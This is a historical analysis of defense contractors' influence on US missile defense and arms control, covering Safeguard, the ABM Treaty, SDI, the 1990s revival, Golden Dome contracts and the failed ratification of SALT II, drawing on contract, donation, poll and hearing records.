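AT&T also had more reason than most contractors to worry about that criticism. A Pentagon ranking from the period, printed in Time, placed it eighth among military contractors, but it earned most of its money from telephone service. Its customers included millions of households, some of them near proposed Sentinel sites, and public regulators controlled its rates. Missile defense work could damage the reputation of its much larger telephone business, and leaving that work would free scarce engineers for telephone research. A firm that earned most of its money from weapons would have needed another military contract to keep its engineers employed, and criticizing the Army's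 program could have made that contract harder to win.

Even AT&T did not campaign against Safeguard. Its executives expressed their doubts in a private meeting, and the company completed its work on the system. Lynn had warned that public knowledge of those doubts "would seal the fate of the program". Burr could not establish what the White House did about the problem.

### How the treaty limited Safeguard

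The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on limiting strategic weapons in November 1969. In April 1970 the American delegation proposed that each country defend only its capital. The Soviets promptly accepted, since they already had a system around Moscow. But the Americans were building their defense sites in missile fields, and the Senate would not pay for one in Washington. In August the United States offered a complete ban without withdrawing its first proposal. In March 1971 Nixon added a third proposal, under which the United States would keep four sites and the Soviets one.

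By January 1971, Kissinger was describing the policy as a muddle. He said the administration was building one defense that Congress would not let it finish, justifying another that would not work, and negotiating for a third that it did not want.

A complete ban would have cost the contractors most. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, pressed for one again in the summer of 1971, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed him. Kissinger thought the Soviets would never agree and built a consensus against the idea in a White House panel. On August 12, Nixon told Smith not to pursue it. Burr's documents on this dispute contain objections from officials and military officers, but he mentions none from a company.

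The final compromise of May 1972 let each side defend its capital and one missile field. Nixon had wanted more, Gallagher writes, but accepted the limit because he feared Congress would end all funding for missile defense. The Senate approved the treaty 88 to 2 in August.

The treaty took less business from contractors than the 12-site plan suggests, because the plan had already shrunk. *Safeguard System*, a chapter of Bell Laboratories' history, reports that in 1971 the government approved construction at a third missile field and planning for a fourth, but later canceled the third site. When the treaty was signed, work was fully under way at two sites, and builders had to stop at the one in Montana.

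The remaining site, near Grand Forks, North Dakota, began operating in April 1975 and had all 100 of its interceptors by October 1. The House voted the next day to deactivate it. The Senate agreed in November but let one radar keep operating. The Army took Safeguard out of service in February 1976. Pentagon witnesses had confirmed that a Soviet attack could overwhelm the site, and the treaty prevented it from becoming part of a larger system. The Ford administration had wanted to keep the site open. According to Burr, Congress had never before ended a nuclear weapons program on its own initiative.

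### What the other contractors did

Little lobbying by Safeguard's other contractors is documented. Spinardi describes the 1969 campaign in detail but reports no lobbying by McDonnell Douglas, Martin Marietta, Raytheon or General Electric. Only two of Burr's 20 documents are mainly about a contractor's views or proposals, and both concern Bell.

The best-known outside group in favor of Safeguard had political rather than corporate leaders: former secretary of state Dean Acheson, former Pentagon official Paul Nitze and strategist Albert Wohlstetter. The Federation of American Scientists, which opposed deployment, attributed the group to supporters of the administration. White House aides also circulated a fundraising letter for a "Committee for the ABM and a Strong America". Contractors would have been obvious donors to approach, but Spinardi does not report who received the letter or who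 gave money.

The opponents of deployment are easier to trace than the contractors because they wanted publicity, whereas a contractor could make its case quietly to the Army or a senator. In April 1969 the Federation of American Scientists joined a coalition against deployment that included the National Council of Churches, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference and several peace groups.

The archives are weak evidence that contractors stayed out of the fight, because Burr and Spinardi worked mainly with papers from the White House and federal agencies. A company that lobbied a senator would have left traces in its own files or the senator's. The work was also widely spread. Bell's list of major subcontractors for Nike-Zeus, a forerunner of Safeguard, has 24 entries in 12 states.

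The companies may also have had little reason to fight the treaty. The Pentagon ranked McDonnell Douglas as its largest contractor, General Electric as fourth and Raytheon as 19th. All three had other weapons to sell. By 1972 Congress had shown it was unlikely to pay for the full 12 sites, so defeating the treaty would not have restored the original market.

### Did Safeguard refute the military-industrial complex thesis?

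Opponents of missile defense feared in 1969 that the first sites would create irresistible pressure for more. Adam Yarmolinsky, a former Pentagon official, warned of the "momentum of the ABM production line". Spinardi argues that Safeguard proved this fear wrong. The United States spent more than $30 billion (in 2010 dollars) on the system, but Congress closed it within months of its opening. He concludes that the vested interests of the military-industrial complex are "far from all-powerful".

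His argument depends on lock-in, the state in which past investment makes a technology hard to stop. Commercial products can become locked in because each sale pays for improvements, or because people build skills and equipment around them, as typists did with the QWERTY keyboard. These effects are weaker for large government projects, which sell few units. William Walker, who studied British nuclear reprocessing, found that such projects become locked in through political commitments, above all contracts and international agreements that are difficult to break. Safeguard was not protected by such commitments. It depended on a coalition that Nixon had assembled from people with different aims, and the coalition broke up.

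Spinardi's evidence refutes the strong version of the thesis, that a weapon becomes unstoppable once enough money has been spent on it. It is much weaker evidence about weapons that the military and its contractors both want, because the Army's missile defense agency was lukewarm about Safeguard and preferred another design, and the leading contractor wanted to leave the program. An enthusiastic industry might have defended Safeguard better.

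The closure is also a weak test of industrial power because of its timing. By 1975 the government had already paid to develop the system and build the site, so closing it mainly saved operating costs. Contractors had lost their chance of large production orders earlier, when Congress held back the additional sites and the treaty then ruled them out. Those decisions are better evidence for Spinardi's argument, because contractors had much more future business to lose.

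Walker's idea of lock-in describes the treaty better than it describes the weapon. The treaty was an international commitment and awkward to break, and the United States did not deploy another defense of its territory until after it withdrew in 2002. A limit can therefore gain some of the permanence that opponents of Safeguard had expected its production to have.

But the treaty did not end work on missile defense. It permitted research, although Carnesale, writing when the debate resumed in the early 1980s, stressed that it tightly restricted development and testing as well as deployment. In February 1972, three months before the signing, the Pentagon was already seeking money for the alternative system to protect missile silos. Offensive programs also grew. General Electric lost future orders for Safeguard's long-range radar but kept its work on MIRVs. Eisenhower's warning concerned the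 influence of the arms industry as a whole, which could lose one weapon without losing much influence or income.

According to Baucom's *Origins of the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1989), the Army kept a research program after the North Dakota site closed but had no plans to deploy anything. The program attracted little public attention until March 1983, when President Reagan announced that he would greatly expand it.

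## Contract and campaign-money records on missile defense, 1983 to 2002

On March 23, 1983, Reagan announced on television an expanded missile defense program, soon named the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) and nicknamed "Star Wars". For the next 19 years, the government paid companies to develop weapons that the ABM Treaty barred it from deploying on the scale Reagan wanted. Records of contracts and campaign donations show how an industry developed around this technology while the treaty was in force.

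### Who started SDI

*A Shield in Space?* (Lakoff and York 1989) traces SDI to Reagan and a few political supporters. In July 1979, as a presidential candidate, Reagan visited the air defense headquarters in Colorado and learned that its staff could track a Soviet missile but not stop it. The next month, his aide Martin Anderson drafted a memo proposing a missile defense. Reagan liked the idea, but another adviser kept it out of the campaign for fear that it would make Reagan look too hawkish.

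After Reagan's election, a retired general, Daniel Graham, founded High Frontier, a group that campaigned for interceptors in orbit. Its contributors included four of Reagan's informal advisers from California, among them the brewer Joseph Coors. High Frontier estimated its system would cost about $24 billion. The Pentagon's research agency estimated $200 billion to $300 billion and judged that it would be ineffective against the Soviet missile force. In January 1982, Coors, two of the other advisers and the physicist Edward Teller met Reagan at the White House and urged him to start a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

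Reagan's staff deliberately bypassed the Pentagon, where they expected opposition. Its highest-ranking technologist, Richard DeLauer, learned of the decision nine hours before the speech.

Lakoff and York found "little if any evidence" that contractors had been promoting a new missile defense program. Both men were critics of SDI and had no obvious reason to protect the industry. But their account relies heavily on what officials remembered, and it could have missed a company's conversations with an Army laboratory. Teller did have an institution behind him, but it was a government weapons laboratory, not a defense company. His protégés at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory were working on an X-ray laser for use against missiles, and he lobbied Reagan for more money for it.

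### Where the early money went

The Council on Economic Priorities, a New York research group that often criticized Pentagon spending, traced about $7 billion in SDI contracts from 1983 to 1986. Its figures appear in United Nations University's *The case of the US Strategic Defence Initiative*. The top 20 recipients got $5.4 billion, or 73.8 percent of the total. Lockheed received the most, $721 million, followed by General Motors, which owned the electronics firm Hughes, with $613 million. Livermore, Boeing and TRW received about $375 million each. The list also included the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Without these three laboratories and Livermore, the top recipients' share falls to about 57 percent.

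Much of the work was older than SDI. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists called the program a "technological orphanage" because it adopted projects that had failed to win approval for other uses. Most of the leading contractors also made offensive weapons. Rockwell and TRW, for example, worked on the MX missile. Senator William Proxmire, a critic of military spending, said that contractors expected SDI to keep them prosperous for another 20 years.

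Five states received 83 percent of the money. California alone received 44 percent, and the other four were New Mexico, Massachusetts, Alabama and Washington. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ May Harm Economy, Research Group Says* gives a similar figure, 85 percent of the major research contracts, and adds that Californians paid only 11.8 percent of federal income tax. This concentration was a political weakness because five states have only ten senators. The SDI office spread smaller sums more widely, including $62 million to research groups at 29 universities in 16 states, but about 6,700 scientists and engineers pledged not to take SDI money.

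Congress steadily increased the program's funding, though by less than Reagan wanted. Funding rose from about $1 billion in 1984, for existing projects, to $3.9 billion in 1988. The administration had requested $5.7 billion for 1988.

### What the contractors gave

The council also counted $6 million in donations from 19 contractors' political action committees to members of Congress who supported SDI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SDI Firms Swell Election Coffers*. Lockheed's committee gave the most, $586,941 in the three years ending in March 1986. Rockwell's gave $457,625 and General Dynamics' gave $452,264.

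These donations match SDI contracts poorly. Rockwell ranked only 12th among recipients of SDI money, and General Dynamics was not in the top 20. The senator who received the most in donations, Bob Packwood, chaired the Finance Committee, which writes tax law. The companies evidently gave with their whole business in mind, so the council's total does not measure what they spent to promote SDI.

House members who received the money voted for more SDI funding 77 percent of the time, and senators who received it opposed cuts 86 percent of the time. These percentages mean little without the rates for members who received nothing. Contribution records alone cannot show that a donation changed a vote, because they contain no evidence of how the member would have voted without it. Jarvis's comparisons for the 1990s came closest, linking contractors' donations to House members' cosponsorship of missile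 defense bills but not to their votes.

Donation records are better evidence of whom companies wanted access to. *Star Wars II*, a 2000 article in *The Nation* by William Hartung and Michelle Ciarrocca of the World Policy Institute, reports that weapons companies' political action committees gave Democrats about 55 percent of their money while Democrats controlled Congress. After Republicans took control in January 1995, the committees gave them twice as much as they gave Democrats. The companies were probably paying for access to whichever party held power.

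### Doubts in the armed services

In February 1983, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Reagan that missile defense deserved more study. Robert McFarlane, then deputy national security adviser, testified five years later that the chiefs had meant a defense of military targets. Reagan knowingly changed the goal to protecting the population.

The military services never became enthusiastic about missile defense. *Why America's Military Services Balk at the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Tarver and Spring 1989) reports that the Joint Chiefs proposed cutting $20 billion from SDI's $40 billion five-year budget. Civilian officials blocked the proposal, and President George H. W. Bush settled on $33 billion. The chiefs feared that deploying defenses would take money from offensive weapons. They also tended to support the ABM Treaty because they thought the Soviets could build defenses faster. Tarver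 and Spring wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that wanted SDI deployed, so blaming cautious generals suited their argument. But *Why the Right Lost the Missile Defense Debate* (Cirincione 1997), written from the opposite political side, describes similar reluctance. It reports that in January 1996 the chiefs wanted to spend no more than $500 million a year on national missile defense.

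The services' doubts are hard to reconcile with Adams's iron triangle, in which companies, the Pentagon and Congress all push for the same weapons. Those doubts may also have made contractors more cautious. The Air Force's chief of staff listed the B-1 bomber and the MX among his priorities but not SDI, so a company that built parts of either weapon had little reason to campaign for a program that might compete with it.

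### The revival of the 1990s

In May 1993, Les Aspin, President Clinton's first defense secretary, declared the Star Wars era over. The government still continued to spend $3 billion to $4 billion a year on missile defense, much of it on protecting troops from short-range missiles. So the companies kept their engineers working on missile defense even when the president did not want a national system.

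Frank Gaffney, a former Reagan official, founded the Center for Security Policy in 1988, and it became the main meeting place for supporters of missile defense. *Tangled Web 2005* (Hartung, Berrigan and colleagues, 2005) found that the center received more than $2.1 million from corporations in its first decade, roughly a quarter of its funding. Boeing, Lockheed Martin and TRW were among the donors, and two Lockheed Martin executives sat on the center's advisory board. Gaffney persuaded Newt Gingrich and Dick Armey to include national missile defense in the Contract with America, the Republicans' platform for the 1994 congressional elections. Missile defense was the only specific weapons program in the document.

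Republican control of Congress did not guarantee success for national missile defense. In February 1995, two dozen House Republicans helped pass an amendment, 218 to 212, that ranked it below short-range defenses and troop readiness. A 1996 bill to require deployment by 2003 collapsed after the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the system could cost $60 billion, compared with the $5 billion the bill's sponsors had given.

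Congress then created a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary and a donor to Gaffney's center. It reported in July 1998 that a country such as North Korea could build a missile able to reach the United States within five years of deciding to do so, while American intelligence agencies had estimated 10 to 15 years. Hartung and colleagues trace the shorter estimate to a briefing by two Lockheed Martin engineers. The briefing is a more direct sign of industry influence than any of the donations, because it connects a company's advice to a particular official finding. But the commission was unanimous, and its members included Richard Garwin, a physicist and longtime critic of missile defense. Six weeks after the report, North Korea fired a missile over Japan.

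Also in 1998, the Pentagon put Boeing in charge of integrating the planned national system. Boeing therefore had a large stake in deployment before Congress made it national policy. The Senate passed the National Missile Defense Act 97 to 3 in March 1999, after Democrats had added language supporting arms reductions. Clinton signed the act but decided in September 2000 that the technology was not ready.

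### Industry or ideology?

Hartung and Ciarrocca argue that contractors were a main force behind this revival. Their evidence includes the companies' support for Gaffney's center and their political spending. World Policy Institute's *Report Documents Domestic “Axis of Influence” Pushing Missile Defense* (2002) states that Boeing, Lockheed Martin, TRW and Raytheon won $6.5 billion in missile defense contracts from 1998 to 2001, 65 percent of the total. It also states that they donated $7.5 million and spent $74 million on lobbying over two election cycles. But the lobbying total covers all their business, because American disclosure reports list the subjects a company lobbied on without dividing the cost among them.

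In *The Strange Rebirth of Missile Defense*, Musgrave attributes the revival to an alliance between Republican strategists and conservative activists. His main evidence is timing. Few conservatives protested in 1993 when Aspin ended SDI, but many demanded deployment once Republicans controlled Congress. Republican leaders promoted the issue in early 1996, dropped it that fall when voters showed no interest, and returned to it in 1998. Musgrave argues that a Congress under contractors' influence would have been less sensitive to political events.

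The timing fits his explanation well, but it does not rule out a substantial role for industry. Contractors could have been waiting for a receptive Congress, and their donations moved to the Republicans at the same time. They were in no hurry because the government was still paying for their research.

The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. In a 2001 statement for the Institute for Public Accuracy, Hartung blamed the revival on an alliance of "right-wing ideologues, cash-hungry contractors and militarists". But he and Ciarrocca had written a year earlier that the strongest push came from believers at conservative think tanks. Gaffney had supported missile defense before any company funded his center, and about three quarters of its money came from elsewhere. Contractors probably enlarged the activists' campaign, but the activists would have campaigned without them.

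### Leaving the ABM Treaty

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Contractors had unusually good access to his administration. The World Policy Institute counted 32 senior appointees who had been executives, consultants or major shareholders of weapons companies, and 22 former associates of Frank Gaffney's Center for Security Policy. Donald Rumsfeld was defense secretary again. Weapons companies had given Bush nearly five times as much as his opponent, Al Gore, even though Gore had promised a larger increase in the Pentagon's budget.

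The companies also gained. Hartung and colleagues report that missile defense contracts rose from $2.7 billion in fiscal 2000 to more than $6 billion in fiscal 2004. Senator Jeff Sessions of Alabama, whose state did much of the work, called the withdrawal from the treaty "a ringing endorsement of Huntsville". But Congress had already raised missile defense funding from $4.2 billion in fiscal 2000 to $7.7 billion in fiscal 2002, while the treaty was still in force, so contractors did not need to end it to get more money in the short term.

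Opposition to the treaty also predated the industry's revival. Teller had opposed it from the start, and most of Reagan's senior foreign policy officials thought it a mistake. The Heritage Foundation regularly published articles against it from 1995. Even Clinton's defense secretary, William Cohen, said in January 1999 that the United States would withdraw if an effective defense required it. Bush had promised during his campaign to deploy a missile defense. These convictions and the fear of North Korean missiles are enough to explain the decision to withdraw, even without pressure from contractors.

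The companies' work nevertheless made it easier for the United States to leave the treaty. Reagan could not have deployed a national missile defense in the 1980s even without the treaty, because nobody knew how to build one. Bush inherited the main parts of a ground-based system from Clinton, and although it was still unreliable, it was close enough to deployment for the treaty to be an immediate obstacle. The treaty permitted research, so the government had been able to pay for the technology that later gave Bush a practical reason to withdraw.

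### Golden Dome

President Trump announced plans for Golden Dome, a new national missile defense, in May 2025. The plans include interceptors in orbit, which the ABM Treaty would have prohibited. Bloomberg Government's *Space Force Awards Secret Contracts for Golden Dome Interceptors* (2025) reports that the Space Force did not name the first companies it paid to develop prototypes. Each contract was worth less than $9 million, below the threshold for detailed disclosure. While the names were withheld, outsiders could not compare the winners with lists of political donors.

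In April 2026, the Space Force named 12 companies with agreements worth up to $3.2 billion to develop space-based interceptors for Golden Dome. Fortune (2026) lists Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics alongside newer companies such as SpaceX and Anduril, and reports that the companies must demonstrate a working capability by 2028. According to Defense One's *Space Force picks firms to develop Golden Dome’s space-based interceptors* (2026), the head of the program concedes that the interceptors may be unaffordable. In July, the Space Force announced another $1.75 billion for L3Harris and Sierra Space to build 36 tracking satellites.

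Contractors could win much larger orders. GovConWire's *Golden Dome Tracker* (2026), which promotes an industry conference, puts the program's possible value at $3.6 trillion over 20 years. The companies' lobbying reports cannot show how much they are spending to win that business, for the same reason that the $74 million total could not. *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the first flights are due in 2027. In November, the program's deputy director said that a stopgap federal budget had not slowed the work, which was continuing on money already committed, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). With no treaty blocking the program, the main threats to these contracts are now technical failure and a Congress unwilling to pay.

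## Polls, hearings and lobbying records on the failure to ratify SALT II

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. In January 1980, after Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate, and the Senate never voted on the treaty. SALT II is a promising case for studying whether an industry blocked an arms limit, because organized opponents spent millions of dollars against it and it never came into force. With no vote to analyze, the evidence consists of polls, committee hearings, head counts of senators and scattered information about the opponents' donors.

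### Seven months in the Senate

The Carter administration was short of votes well before the signing. Two days after the November 1978 elections, Madeleine Albright, who handled relations with Congress for the National Security Council, wrote that the administration would have to win over 20 of the 24 undecided senators, as Kreps, Saunders and Schultz report in *The Ratification Premium*. In the spring of 1979, Alan Cranston, the Democratic whip, counted 40 senators strongly in favor, ten leaning in favor, 20 undecided, ten probably opposed and 20 firmly opposed, according to Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*. The treaty needed 67 votes if every senator voted, so Carter had to keep all 50 likely supporters and win 17 of the 20 undecided senators.

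The Foreign Relations Committee held hearings that summer. The fullest study of the debate, Dan Caldwell's *The Dynamics of Domestic Politics and Arms Control* (1991), relies heavily on interviews with participants. Caldwell concluded that the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in the second half of August.

At the end of August, a dispute inside the government about a Soviet brigade in Cuba became public. The brigade had been there since the missile crisis of 1962, and officials disagreed about whether it was a combat unit. The news delayed the hearings and made senators less confident that American intelligence could catch Soviet violations of a treaty. The Foreign Relations Committee still approved SALT II in November, by 9 votes to 6, but in December the Armed Services Committee issued a report condemning it.

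The historian Oyos judges that ratification was too close to call by the time Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in late December. Carter then asked only for a delay, though histories often say he withdrew the treaty. The Hoover Institution's *Committee on the Present Danger records, 1976-1992* notes that the Senate never explicitly rejected it.

### What the polls measured

Public support for SALT II fell quickly in 1979. NBC News and the Associated Press asked people whether they favored or opposed "this new SALT agreement". Gallup reported opinions on ratification only for people it considered informed. Platt gives both sets of results in *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance* (RAND Corporation, 1982).

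| Poll | Date | In favor | Opposed | Not sure or no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News/AP | April 1979 | 72% | 19% | 8% |
| NBC News/AP | July 1979 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| NBC News/AP | September 1979 | 43% | 50% | 7% |
| Gallup, informed people | March 1979 | 27% | 9% | 9% |
| Gallup, informed people | March 1980 | 26% | 26% | 9% |

The Gallup rows add up to only 45 and 61 percent, so the figures are apparently percentages of everyone interviewed, with no row for uninformed people. If so, the share of people who were informed and supported the treaty hardly changed over the year, while the share who were informed and opposed it almost tripled. The treaty seems to have gained opponents as more people learned about it.

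Many of the 72 percent who favored it in April probably knew very little about it. In a 1977 Roper poll, about a third of respondents had never heard of SALT. In January 1979, CBS and the New York Times found that a substantial majority did not know which countries were negotiating. Senator Joseph Biden joked that half the people didn't know the difference between SALT and pepper.

Most people did support the idea of arms control. Harris found in March 1977 that 77 percent favored a new SALT agreement to limit nuclear warheads and missiles, and the figure stayed between 67 and 80 percent through 1979. In late 1980, 83 percent considered a nuclear arms limitation agreement between the two superpowers vital. Yet after that year's election, 64 percent told Harris they agreed with President-elect Reagan that SALT II "should be scrapped" and negotiations started again. That question probably inflated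 opposition to the treaty, because it attributed the view to a man who had just won an election and paired scrapping the treaty with new talks.

SALT II lost 29 points in the NBC/AP polls, 22 of them by July 1979, before the news about the brigade and long before the invasion of Afghanistan. Broader public attitudes toward military strength were already changing. In July 1978, more Americans thought the country needed to be as strong as the Soviet Union than thought it needed to be stronger. By October 1979, 49 percent wanted superiority and 43 percent preferred equality. The share who told Gallup that the country spent too little on defense rose from 32 percent in 1978 to 51 percent in 1981. The treaty's equal ceilings for both sides conflicted with the public's growing preference for superiority.

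### The opponents and their donors

The treaty's opponents began organizing before Carter took office. The Committee on the Present Danger announced its formation on November 11, 1976, nine days after the election. Its leaders included Paul Nitze, a former arms control negotiator, and Eugene Rostow, a former under secretary of state. It published pamphlets warning of Soviet military strength, and early in 1977 it opposed Carter's choice of Paul Warnke as chief arms negotiator. The Senate confirmed Warnke 58 to 40. Platt points out that the 40 votes against him were six more than opponents would need to defeat a treaty.

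The Committee on the Present Danger started with little money. Nelson (1976), an Associated Press reporter, wrote that 40 contributors had given it about $75,000, much of it from the committee's own executive committee. A critical profile, the International Relations Center's *Committee on the Present Danger* (1989), traces the start-up grant to David Packard of the electronics company Hewlett-Packard, Nixon's former deputy defense secretary. It also lists $300,000 from foundations and a trust connected with Richard Scaife, whose family fortune came partly from Gulf Oil. In 1984 the committee raised its $300,000 budget from 1,100 contributors, an average of less than $300 each, and accepted no more than $10,000 a year from any one source.

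These accounts don't establish whether the committee refused money from defense contractors. Neither the profile nor the Hoover Institution's history mentions such a rule. The profile emphasizes the committee's ties to the arms industry but names no missile builder among its donors, and the $10,000 ceiling would have kept any one company's share small. But the founding board included former executives of Honeywell and Olin, which both did military work, and contractors' executives could have given as individuals. The Hoover Institution holds the committee's financial records, which may show whether it had such a rule.

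The American Security Council had closer ties to contractors. Robert Wood, a retired general who had helped build the retailer Sears, founded it in the 1950s with the publisher of the Chicago Tribune. According to Militarist Monitor's *American Security Council Foundation*, Sears and Motorola helped pay for its early work, which included collecting files on suspected communists. In the 1970s the council created the Coalition for Peace Through Strength, an alliance of members of Congress and private groups that lobbied for larger military budgets and against the SALT treaties. The coalition produced a film, *The SALT Syndrome*, that suggested Carter was unilaterally disarming the country, according to SourceWatch's *American Security Council*.

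Spartacus Educational's *American Security Council* names General Dynamics, General Electric, Lockheed, Boeing, Motorola and McDonnell Douglas among the council's important funders. Powerbase's *American Security Council, extract from The "Terrorism" Industry*, a book extract on a website critical of the council, describes the council as "heavily funded" by Lockheed, Boeing and General Dynamics. Neither source gives amounts or dates for the companies' donations. Together they make it likely that contractors supported the council, but not that they did so because of SALT II. The council also campaigned for the B-1 bomber and the MX missile, in which its contractor donors had a more obvious interest.

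A February 1982 letterhead in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *American Security Council and Coalition for Peace through Strength* lists some 30 coalition co-chairmen from outside Congress. One was a vice president of McDonnell Douglas, who was also one of about a dozen retired officers on the list. The preacher Jerry Falwell and the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly were co-chairmen too. Judging by these names, the coalition looks more like an alliance of conservatives and retired officers than an industry lobby, though the letterhead dates from two years after the SALT II debate.

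The International Relations Center reports that the council, the Conservative Caucus and the American Conservative Union together spent almost $4 million opposing SALT II. The figure, which comes from Jerry Sanders's *Peddlers of Crisis*, a critical history of the Committee on the Present Danger, does not separate contractors' money from anyone else's.

Retired officers gave the opposition much of its authority. Lieutenant General Edward Rowny had represented the Joint Chiefs at the negotiations but resigned just before the signing. On July 12 he told the Foreign Relations Committee that the treaty would not slow the Soviet buildup. Daniel Graham, the retired general who later founded High Frontier, told a Senate subcommittee that a growing Soviet advantage would deter the United States from protecting its interests abroad.

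Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, was the treaty's most important opponent in the Senate. Cranston said there would be "no contest" if Jackson supported it. The administration put some of Jackson's ideas into its first proposal to the Soviets, promised his subcommittee a meeting with Secretary of State Cyrus Vance every two weeks, and kept Rowny on the delegation at his request. Jackson still compared SALT II to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

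Boeing's interests are a poor explanation for Jackson's opposition to SALT II. Critics called him the "senator from Boeing" because the company's main factories were in his state, but the treaty let Boeing go ahead with its air-launched cruise missile, and Jackson had demanded equal limits for both countries since 1972.

### Nunn's price and the MX missile

Carter had particular trouble reassuring senators who worried about Soviet power. In his first two years he had canceled the B-1 bomber, closed the Minuteman III production line and decided not to deploy the neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon that kills mainly by radiation. Kreps and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain why a president with such a record has to offer more to get a treaty ratified. A president who wants to cut military spending anyway might sign an agreement even if he expected the Soviets to cheat. Most senators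 lack the information to judge that risk themselves, so they distrust his assurances. A hawkish senator with expertise can reassure them. In the model, they believe the endorsement even if everyone knows the president obtained it with a side payment, provided the endorser is hawkish enough.

After failing to win over Jackson and the Senate Republican leader, Howard Baker, Carter needed the support of Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat with a reputation for military expertise. Carter's staff believed other senators would follow Nunn. One of those senators, Lawton Chiles of Florida, told a reporter that SALT was so complicated that "you look around for somebody you can trust." Nunn had concerns about verification, but mainly he wanted a larger defense budget. On August 2, he and two colleagues asked Carter for annual increases of at least 4 to 5 percent after inflation, compared with the 3 percent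 Carter had requested.

Carter at first resisted raising defense spending, partly because inflation was high and partly because liberal senators objected to a treaty that came with more weapons. He made a partial concession in October, and on December 12 he announced an increase of around 4 percent. Five days later, Nunn and 18 other senators complained to Carter that the country was still losing ground militarily. Even so, Nunn was reportedly leaning toward ratification, and he had voted against releasing the Armed Services Committee's hostile report. Carter later said Nunn's use of the treaty to get higher defense spending was legitimate.

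The MX decision looks like a similar concession to win doubters' approval of the treaty. In June 1979, shortly before the signing, Carter approved full-scale development of the ten-warhead missile. SALT II allowed each side one new type of ICBM. A protocol to the treaty banned the deployment of mobile ICBMs, but it would expire before the MX was ready. Carter could therefore promise doubters a major new weapon without violating the treaty.

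The evidence of bargaining is stronger for the defense budget than for the MX. Kreps and colleagues quote an anonymous Pentagon official who wrote that the Joint Chiefs supported SALT II as part of a "silent bargaining process" to strengthen American defenses. But the Air Force wanted the MX for military reasons, and Oyos describes the missile as part of Carter's effort to maintain a rough balance with the Soviet Union. The MX probably served both bargaining and military purposes. Nixon also approved new weapons alongside SALT I, though he wanted those anyway.

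### Why contractors could gain either way

SALT II would have eliminated little of American contractors' work. According to Time, the Pentagon had about 2,240 missile launchers and bombers, ten below the treaty's final ceiling, while the Soviets would have had to dismantle about 250. The treaty would not have stopped the MX, the new Trident submarine missile or the air-launched cruise missile.

Administration officials expected spending on strategic weapons to rise whether or not the Senate approved the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT II* (1979), a collection of quotations from both sides, includes two of their estimates. Leslie Gelb of the State Department predicted an increase of 20 to 40 percent with the treaty and 50 to 60 percent without it. Defense Secretary Harold Brown testified in July 1979 that planned forces would cost about $50 billion over roughly five years, and that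 matching an unrestricted Soviet buildup could cost another $10 billion to $30 billion.

By these figures, contractors would have done well either way, but better if the treaty failed. But Carter's officials were promoting the treaty as a way to save money, so they had a reason to exaggerate the cost of failure. Rostow called such estimates fanciful. John Lehman, who later became Reagan's Navy secretary, argued that rejecting the treaty would not require a crash program.

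The opponents' $4 million campaign budget was also small compared with the estimates. If contractors had believed that defeating SALT II would bring them even $10 billion, they could easily have paid for the whole campaign. They may have doubted the estimates, or preferred not to offend the Pentagon while it supported the treaty. They also had more direct ways to win business. The cancellation of the B-1 had cost Rockwell far more than SALT II would have, and the company could fight for its bomber whether or not the Senate approved the treaty.

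### Rival explanations for the failure

Opponents argued that the treaty failed on its merits. They objected above all that it let the Soviets keep their largest missiles, did too little to restrict their Backfire bomber and would be hard to verify. Some of these concerns lost Carter votes. Senator John Glenn doubted that the United States could detect Soviet violations after losing its monitoring posts in Iran, and he eventually opposed the treaty. But the Joint Chiefs backed SALT II, and Senator Sam Nunn was willing to support it in return for a larger military budget, so its terms alone probably did not prevent ratification.

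Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, said that SALT lay "buried in the sands of Ogaden", a reference to Soviet intervention in the Horn of Africa in 1977 and 1978. Soviet conduct ended the debate, because no administration could have won 67 votes in the weeks after the invasion of Afghanistan. It is less clear whether Soviet conduct explains why the Senate had still not voted on the treaty by December 1979.

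Platt blames the administration's political management. He says officials presented the treaty as a modest step toward a better one, which drew attention to its shortcomings and discouraged liberals who might have defended it. Technical experts ran the campaign for the treaty until the signing. Glenn asked for a simple chart showing how well the United States could verify each limit and waited about eight months for it. At a closed hearing in October 1977, Vance was so unsure of the details that Nunn asked who was in charge of the negotiations. Carter also intervened against Baker in Baker's 1978 reelection campaign, although he would need Baker's help with moderate Republicans.

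Platt contrasts this record with Nixon's skillful handling of SALT I. The comparison may be unfair to Carter. If Kreps and colleagues are right, hawkish presidents face less suspicion when they sign arms agreements, so Nixon would have had an easier time even if his campaign had been as clumsy as Carter's.

Delay was probably Carter's most damaging mistake. He inherited a nearly finished agreement from President Ford, but in March 1977 he proposed much deeper cuts, which the Soviets rejected. The treaty he signed more than two years later largely followed the terms that Ford and Brezhnev had agreed on in 1974. Brzezinski thought the Senate would probably have approved SALT II if the negotiators had finished 8 to 12 months earlier. Caldwell concluded that Carter should have completed it quickly and presented it as Nixon's treaty. On this view, Carter's mistakes compounded the effect of Soviet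 conduct, because the delay left the treaty exposed to the crises of late 1979.

The campaign by the Committee on the Present Danger and its allies fits the early decline in the polls better than the crises do. Platt thinks their arguments were influential because Americans were already worried about Soviet strength and had begun to put the Vietnam War behind them. Wayman found that senators were consistent on arms control, so the campaign probably did more to encourage doubts among undecided senators than to convert supporters.

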